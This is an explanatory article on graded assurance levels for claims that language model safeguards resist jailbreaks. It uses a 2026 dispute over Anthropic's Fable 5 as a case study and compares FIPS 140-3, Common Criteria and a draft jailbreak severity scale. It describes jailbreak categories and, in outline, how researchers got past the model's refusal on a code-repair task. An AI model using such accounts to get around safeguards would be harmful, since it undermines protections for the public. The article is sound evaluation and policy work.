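# Graded assurance levels for claims that a language model resists attack

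## Robustness claims and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can help with harmful tasks such as breaking into computer systems. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving such help. People try to get past them, and developers and governments make claims about how well the safeguards resist. Some other security products carry an assurance level, a named grade that specifies the evidence required before anyone may make a claim about the product. No agreed levels exist for language model safeguards. In June 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over a single finding about one model, Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for almost three weeks.

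### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers usually combine several safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, restricted some kinds of access, and searched past usage for patterns of misuse. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those that look harmful. Each safeguard has weaknesses, but an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

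Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, so a developer has to decide which mistake it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent but that the company chooses to block because some harmful requests look much like them. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

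A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory beyond it, so the help the user obtains is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can use them only for that behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Outsiders found one when Anthropic invited them to attack an earlier generation of its classifiers.

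### The parts of a robustness claim

Robustness, in the general sense, is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners to determine what a robustness audit should cover. They define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions, according to stated acceptance criteria. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy on test images with a given amount of visual noise. Testing the classifier with noise does not show that it will cope with fog or blur, because evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not always apply to other kinds.

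For safeguards, the most important condition is a person who wants them to fail. The "specified conditions" are then assumptions about what that attacker knows and can do, which Owotogbe and colleagues call a threat model. A claim that leaves out the attacker is worth even less than a noise test that leaves out the amount of noise, because an attacker, unlike visual noise, tries again after a failure.

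The claim "Our model is robust to jailbreaks" identifies a system only loosely and includes none of the other parts. The table compares it with a testable version. The details are invented for illustration.

| Part of the claim | "Our model is robust to jailbreaks" | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our model" | Version 2.1 of the model, as sold through the public website, with the classifiers and account monitoring in force on March 1 |
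| Required behaviour | Missing | The system does not write working code that exploits a software vulnerability |
| Attacker | Missing | One experienced tester with an ordinary paid account, knowledge of published jailbreaks, no view of the model's internals and 40 hours to spend |
| Acceptance criterion | Missing | Out of 20 such testers, at most one obtains working code for more than two of ten set tasks; a referee runs the code to check |

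A sceptical buyer could hire twenty testers and show that the long version is false. Nobody can do that with the short version, because the developer can answer any counterexample by saying they meant a different kind of jailbreak. The long version also covers much less, leaving out a team of ten attackers, one attacker working for a year, and requests about biological weapons. The entry for the system also matters, because Fable 5's classifiers sit outside the model and a test of the model alone would miss a large part of what protects it.

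Anthropic's wording at the launch of Fable 5 fell between the two versions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release", a phrase that includes no attacker and no criterion beyond the decision to release. Anthropic also made a more specific claim, quoted by ITPro, that an external bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red teams, who attack a system to test it, had not found one either, according to the company. Readers can tell from this what kind of failure the testers were looking for and roughly how hard they looked, but not how skilled they were or how many tasks a jailbreak had to unlock to count as universal. The claim would also be true however many narrow jailbreaks existed.

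### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public. When its classifiers blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release, and its researchers found what they described as a way past the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard of the finding almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary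 Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models concerned him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's own public account is a short statement from a spokesperson, who told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

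The finding came when Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over military uses of the company's models. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had also objected when Anthropic gave Mythos access to a foreign telecommunications firm that they suspected of ties to China, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

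A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned the company at about 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened civil and criminal penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but gave no reason for the restriction. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department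 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest early explanation in a post summarised by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner both sides trusted had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it acted reluctantly after he declined. Anthropic had itself wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, so Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate it had to be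 serious.

This argument has some force. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. An official who learns of a gap in the safeguards on a Thursday cannot know by Friday how wide it is. Officials also had a reason for singling out Anthropic. They told Axios that they did not regard other developers' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

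Some of the officials' claims went beyond the public evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which drew on administration officials, reported that the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Nothing made public about Amazon's report supports this. People close to Anthropic also deny that the company ever refused a fix. A person familiar with the matter told the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

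The government gave its account on the record in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, does such assessments. No other department had reviewed the letter, and Kessler said that none had to.

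### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the evening of the withdrawal, described a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company conceded that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It said it had aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It argued that no developer could release a model if one narrow finding were enough to recall it.

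Anthropic then tested its argument by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that other available models could not provide.

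Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, went further and denied that there had been any bypass. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she believed at the time that no other outside expert had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an initial request but complied with a later one, which she regards as an everyday request to repair code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, as defenders do daily. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted.

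Moussouris's judgement carries weight because Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. However, Anthropic picked Moussouris to read the report. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the technical reading that there was no jailbreak, but argues that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked.

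### The return of the model

Anthropic changed its safeguards by training a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

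The 99% figure covers only one technique, fixed in advance. It is good evidence that someone who copies Amazon's method will now fail, but weak evidence about whether someone who alters the method after it fails will also fail.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not quantify the increase but promised to reduce it. For comparison, the earlier classifiers that Anthropic had opened to outside attack raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. Moussouris had warned that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defensive work, and the extra blocked requests are a drawback of that kind.

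CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict, which favours the company. If its account is accurate, the verdict seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after a risk evaluation of the kind that Kessler attributed to CAISI, yet CAISI thought highly of the safeguards in place at the time. The two judgements could both be sound if the two bodies asked different questions, such as how hard the safeguards are to defeat and how much damage would follow if someone defeated them, but neither body published the question it asked.

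The government also did not explain why it had changed its mind. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed commitments by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These are promises about Anthropic's conduct and do not include a test that the safeguards had to pass. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

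### What neither side could show

The public evidence favours Anthropic on what an attacker stood to gain from Amazon's technique, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert the company chose. It is harder to say whether the safeguards had failed, because nobody had written down what they were supposed to do.

The required behaviour is the clearest example of the difficulty. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. It classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. The classifiers let through much of the low-risk work but should stop exploit development. Amazon's finding fits any of the three categories, depending on whether one looks at the repairs, the flaws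 the model identified, or the single piece of code that demonstrated an attack. Judged by that code, the safeguards did fail, though only once and with little consequence. If both sides had had such a list on June 11, they could at least have argued about which category applied.

No one had specified the attacker either. Anthropic cited thousands of hours of testing, and Amazon had its result within two days of the release. These facts do not conflict, because the testing supported a claim about universal jailbreaks and Amazon had found something much smaller. But no one had said how long a skilled professional with ordinary access should need to find a minor jailbreak, or a narrow harmful one, so one side could see two days as scandalous while the other saw it as trivial.

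Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but many security experts believed every existing model would fail that standard. Anthropic's public defence relied on the absence of a universal jailbreak, a standard a model could meet while still giving a good deal of harmful help one piece at a time. Any useful grade would have to lie between these two standards. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. With its partners, it began drafting a scale for grading individual jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Meanwhile, the government was setting up a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

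An assurance level for safeguards would have to settle such matters before anyone reports a finding. It would have to specify which product, version and configuration the claim covers, what the product must refuse to do, and what skill, access, time and money the attacker is assumed to have. It would also need to state how much testing supports the claim, who did the testing, what result would have counted as failure, and how long and after which system changes the claim remains valid.

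## Three things a level can grade: strength, confidence and severity

Security standards use the word "level" for three different things. Strength is what a product must do, such as erase its secret keys when somebody opens the case. Confidence is how much evidence there is that the product does it. Severity is how much damage a particular flaw could cause. A weak product can have a high confidence level. For example, a laboratory could test a cheap bicycle lock for months and establish beyond doubt that it withstands a saw for only thirty seconds. Strength and confidence are still easy to confuse, because both seem to measure how secure a product is.

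In the Fable 5 dispute, the two sides often argued about different things. Officials who wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass were setting a standard for strength. Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing, which concerned confidence. Amazon had found a single flaw, and the importance of that flaw depended on its severity.

### Strength: what the product must do

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in 2019 and took most of its content from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates the results. The standard has four levels, each building on the one below.

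Level 1 requires approved encryption methods that work correctly on ordinary production-quality equipment. It requires almost no physical protection, so a program on a normal office computer can qualify.

Level 2 also requires a device to have seals, coatings or locks that show whether somebody has tried to get inside. Operators must prove that they hold a particular role, such as administrator. Software on a general-purpose computer cannot achieve a higher level.

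At Level 3, the module must erase its unencrypted keys if somebody opens a cover. It must identify operators individually, and unencrypted keys may enter or leave only through a protected channel. Attackers can use extreme temperatures and voltages to make a chip malfunction, so the vendor must either build in a defence or pass tests showing that the module stays secure.

Level 4 suits devices that an attacker may be able to work on undisturbed. The module must detect an attempt to get through its casing from any direction, and must then erase its keys at once. The built-in defence against extreme temperatures and voltages becomes compulsory, and operators need more than one proof of identity.

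A buyer can tell roughly from a module's FIPS 140-3 level what will happen if a thief tries to open the device. The encryption may be identical at all four levels, since much of the increase is in protection against people who can touch the hardware. The standard divides its requirements into eleven areas, and a module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any area that applies to it, so an excellent casing cannot make up for weak operator checks. One area covers how the vendor designed and tested the module, so the levels do not grade strength alone, but most of what changes between levels is what the product does.

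Language model safeguards have no comparable set of levels, though some proposals come close. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, which required stronger protections for more dangerous models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving NIST, the US national laboratories and the US defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a set of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI has a more modest proposal, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes as a shared baseline of defences that developers already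 use.

Hazard levels grade how dangerous the model is, and that grade determines how strong its safeguards must be. A dangerous model with strong safeguards might pose no more risk than a weak model with none, although the two would be at opposite ends of a hazard scale. FIPS 140-3 leaves the assessment of danger to the buyer, who knows what the keys protect.

A strength level also has to specify what the safeguards must block. The list Anthropic published for Fable 5's classifiers comes closest to such a requirement. It divides uses into benign, low-risk, high-risk and prohibited. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals do high-risk work every day, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, but Anthropic expects to block this work until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate users.

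Categories like these could serve as levels of strength, but one of the boundaries depends on what other models can do. Finding a software vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. So whenever a rival releases a better model, Fable 5 may do more under the list, and the requirement weakens even though its wording stays the same.

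### Confidence: how much evidence supports the claim

Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, grades evidence. Governments in North America and Europe developed it in the 1990s to replace their separate national schemes, and manufacturers use it for products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards.

In Common Criteria, the target of evaluation is the exact product, version and configuration under test. A Protection Profile sets out the security needs for a type of product, such as smart cards, and is often written by government agencies or groups of buyers. A Security Target covers one product and lists the threats it counters, the conditions assumed and the security functions it provides. The manufacturer writes the Security Target, either based on a Protection Profile or from scratch.

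The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, determines how thoroughly a laboratory checks the product against its Security Target.

| Level | Official name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the product against a description of its functions and look for publicly known vulnerabilities |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design and its own test results; evaluators repeat some of the tests and analyse the design for vulnerabilities |
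| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The developer tests more completely and shows that it controls its development environment |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators see a detailed design and source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a notation with fixed rules and shows that the code is well structured |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The developer adds a mathematical model of the security policy and follows a stricter development process |
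| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer supplies a mathematical specification and design, with proof that they correspond; evaluators repeat all the developer's tests |

Mathematical proof takes so much work that EAL7 is practical only for small products with few functions. The levels also partly grade strength. Evaluators attack the product, and higher levels require it to withstand attackers with more attack potential, a score for the effort an attack takes. But the evaluators work within the terms of the Security Target, so even the highest level doesn't cover a threat that the manufacturer left out of it.

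Microsoft's Windows 2000 is the standard example of what can go wrong. In October 2002 it received EAL4 certification, with an additional requirement for fixing flaws. Its Security Target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency had written for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile covered accidental or casual attempts to break in, but not determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It required evidence only at EAL3 or above, so Microsoft had supplied more evidence than the profile demanded.

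Ten months later the Blaster worm spread across Windows 2000 and Windows XP computers through a flaw in a network service. The certificate was still accurate, because evaluators had confirmed with some care that Windows 2000 was suitable for an office where users could be trusted, and an outsider's worm fell outside those conditions. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro had made much the same criticism when the certificate came out. A buyer who saw only "EAL4" would have learned how carefully evaluators had checked the product but not what they had checked it for. The US scheme later stopped evaluating products against an EAL alone and now requires them to conform to an approved Protection Profile, which specifies the security functions and the tests for that type of product.

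An evaluation of a language model could easily repeat the Windows problem. Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of the activities on its out-of-scope list. Even a perfect evaluation of the cyber classifiers would not show a bank whether criminals could use the model to defraud its customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most developed scale of confidence for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels grade audits in which outside experts use unpublished information from a leading developer to check its claims about safety and security. Depending on the level and scope, auditors might see the model's internals, its training records and the company's governance documents, and interview staff.

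The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly assess only a particular system. For instance, an auditor might conclude that one model's classifiers performed as the company described, but would have little protection against a company that withheld its worst test results. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risk across the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier AI developer to start at AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

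Auditors at AAL-3 would take even less for granted. They could rule out being deceived by the company about something important only at AAL-4. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even the most thorough audit now available leaves some room for a determined company to mislead its auditor. The proposal calls for research and pilot audits to make both levels feasible.

Like the EALs, the AALs grade evidence, but their subject is much wider. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because harm can also come from stolen models, poor decisions by managers or systems that a company uses only internally. Deliberate misuse is one of their four categories of risk, alongside unintended behaviour by the AI, information security and social effects such as addiction. This breadth suits an insurer or an investor, but a company-wide grade is too coarse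 for somebody who wants to know whether a particular attacker could get past a particular model's safeguards. A grade for Anthropic as a whole would not distinguish between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model but very different safeguards.

An AAL also does not specify an attacker. An auditor could establish at AAL-2 that a company's safeguards stop only casual users. The proposal offers some protection against the Windows problem, because auditors would judge a company by regulations and the industry's best practices as well as its own claims. But that works only if the best practices include a standard for resisting attack, and no agreed standard exists.

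### Severity: how bad one bypass is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual measure of severity for ordinary software. It scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage that does to the affected systems and their data. CVSS fits jailbreaks poorly because a jailbreak changes what a model will do, often without harming the servers it runs on. The damage comes later, outside those systems, if the user acts on the answer.

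Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), adapts the idea. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled it on CVSS and drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

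- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that would significantly speed up an expert, with severe consequences if misused, scores 4, the maximum. If the model produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, the score falls.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
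- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. They may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

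Applying the scale to the Fable 5 dispute would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed. Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the finding CJS-0, the lowest grade. Officials who believed that the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5 would have scored its capability gain near the maximum. The two sides could then have settled most of the argument by running the same tasks on other models, which Anthropic did only after the withdrawal.

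The scale is less useful when the assessor has an interest in the result. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that developers listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide for themselves when to update safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so this account draws on experience but comes from an interested party. The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from marking a jailbreak down after the calculation, but the developer can still give low scores on the four axes, which all require judgement.

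A jailbreak's severity can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. A jailbreak that used a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would have a CJS level of zero because it adds no capability, since every security scanner already detects the flaw. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and does not fall as the flaw becomes familiar, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 that it received in 2021.

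A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because a jailbreak that only gives help anyone can get elsewhere doesn't need an urgent fix. But it could be misleading over several years. If every developer compares its model with everyone else's, each new release raises the baseline for the next, and models could become much more dangerous without any single jailbreak counting as severe. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would reveal that drift, but developers using it would eventually rate trivial findings as critical. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests the industry might benefit from a common approach. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

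In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own severity rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that takes into account capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes. The more important difference between the two schemes may be who proposed them. Anthropic drew up its scale, with help from partners, days after a public dispute over its own model, and rivals and officials had reason to be wary of it. A rating from a body that includes several competitors has a better chance of becoming the common language that Anthropic said it wanted, although the Forum's members are still the companies whose products the rating would apply to.

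### A tested system with a bypass and an untested system without one

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two language models. Skilled outsiders have spent 2,000 hours attacking the first and have found one universal jailbreak, which they rate CJS-4. The second has no reported jailbreaks, but nobody has seriously tested it.

The untested model's cleaner record is very weak evidence that it is safer, because the absence of reports matters only to the extent that somebody would probably have found and reported a problem. Suppose that four out of five models of this kind have an undiscovered severe jailbreak. If testers would find and report it nine times out of ten, and they report nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 80% to about 29%. If hardly anyone is looking, and the chance that somebody would find and report it is only 5%, the same lack of reports lowers the figure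 from 80% to about 79%. These numbers are invented, but the second case may be common. Gleave found that, at the time of writing, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For other developers' models, "none reported" may mean only that a researcher had nowhere to send the report.

There is plenty of evidence about the tested model, but it counts against the claim that the model resists universal jailbreaks. A high grade for confidence therefore means that testers have examined a particular claim thoroughly. The claim may have failed, so the grade does not mean that the system is probably secure. A different claim about the same model could survive, for example that skilled attackers need hundreds of hours to find a universal jailbreak. That would be useful to a buyer worried about amateurs, but only until the technique becomes public, because an amateur can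 then copy it in minutes.

Severity describes the jailbreak that the testers found, so the untested model has no severity grade. This is different from CJS-0. A finding is graded CJS-0 only after somebody has examined it and decided that it gave attackers nothing new.

On this information, I would not call either model safe. A sensible buyer would usually prefer the tested one once its developer had fixed the jailbreak and the testers had attacked it again. Until then, the buyer should avoid both for any use where a jailbreak could do serious harm.

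### Whether one grade can cover all three

Buyers and officials like a single grade because they can compare products quickly and write it into a contract. The simplest way to produce one is to score each quality and add up the results, but this would work badly for the two imaginary models. If a known jailbreak lowers the total and a lack of testing does not, the untested model gets the higher grade, and developers learn that they score better by not testing. If testing adds enough points to outweigh the jailbreak, the tested model keeps a good grade while criminals are using the jailbreak.

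Combined scores already exist for narrower purposes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common ways of getting round its refusals. The score also depends on whether the model answers harmless requests, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. People choosing a model can use the index to quickly compare how models behave under the same tests. Because the attacks are common ones, a good score is only weak evidence that a model would resist a new attack. Two models could also reach the same score with quite different weaknesses.

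A single grade makes more sense as a set of conditions that a system must meet together. FIPS 140-3 already takes this approach across its eleven areas, and a Protection Profile similarly specifies both the functions a product needs and the evidence for them. A grade for safeguards could require that they stop a stated attacker from obtaining stated kinds of help, that outside testers have spent a stated amount of effort trying to break them, and that no known jailbreak above a stated severity remains open. Both imaginary models would fail to meet such a grade, the tested one because it has an open jailbreak and the untested one because it lacks evidence.

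A single overall level would lose detail, because the two models would both fail for opposite reasons, and a buyer would want to know why each one failed. FIPS 140-3 certificates address this by listing a module's level in each area where it differs from the overall level. A certificate for a language model could do the same for strength, confidence and open jailbreaks. It would also need to identify the Security Target or its equivalent, so that nobody could advertise the level without the conditions behind it.

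Severity is the most awkward of the three to include because it depends on what help other models offer, which changes over time. Suppose a model loses its grade over a CJS-3 jailbreak and the developer does nothing. A year later, rival models offer the same help to anyone who asks, so the capability gain drops to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0. If the grade depended only on the current severity of open jailbreaks, the model would get it back even though its safeguards were no stronger. The developer's claim that the safeguards block this kind of help would still be false, even if officials might reasonably decide that the jailbreak was no longer an emergency. The grade should therefore return only after the developer has fixed the safeguards or withdrawn the claim.

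## Specifying the attacker

A grade that requires safeguards to stop "a stated attacker" needs a way to describe that attacker. Common Criteria evaluators use a method called attack potential. They take an attack that works, add up points for the time, skill and other resources it needs, and check whether the product was supposed to withstand an attacker that strong. The method was built for products such as firewalls and smart cards, and parts of it suit language models badly, but it still provides the most detailed list available of what a level must specify about an attacker.

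### How evaluators score an attack

The points in this section come from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 18045. According to JISEC's *CC/CEM*, Japan's certification scheme still treated that edition as current in April 2026. A new edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May. Its foreword lists revised terminology and evaluator tasks as the main changes and does not mention the points.

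Evaluators score five factors:

- Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to notice a possible weakness, develop an attack and carry it out.
- Expertise is general skill with this type of product. A proficient person knows how such products behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and tampering with hardware.
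- Knowledge of the target is inside information. Restricted information is what the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical information.
- Window of opportunity is how much access the attack needs, in time or in copies of the product. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred. Anything more is "difficult".
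- Equipment is standard if anybody can readily get it, specialised if an attacker can buy or build it without undue effort, and bespoke if it is custom-made, restricted or very expensive.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
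| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

If an attacker cannot get enough access, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in practice. They assign no points for motivation, because the Common Criteria Maintenance Board found it hard to turn into a probability of attack. Motivation affects the rating only through the skill and resources a motivated person is willing to gather. The Board warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

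The evaluators first list the attacks that might work where the product will be used and estimate the points for each. If they cannot tell from analysis alone whether an attack would succeed, they try it. They then discard the attacks that failed and look up the band for each one that worked.

The band determines which vulnerability analysis requirements the product can meet. Common Criteria calls these requirements AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

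| Points for the successful attack | Band | Requirements the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A low score counts against the product because it means that a weak attacker can succeed, and one such attack is enough to fail the evaluation. If a developer aims for AVA_VAN.5 and an attack worth 21 points works, the product fails, however many other attacks it stopped. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same Basic attacker and differ in how hard the evaluators look for weaknesses.

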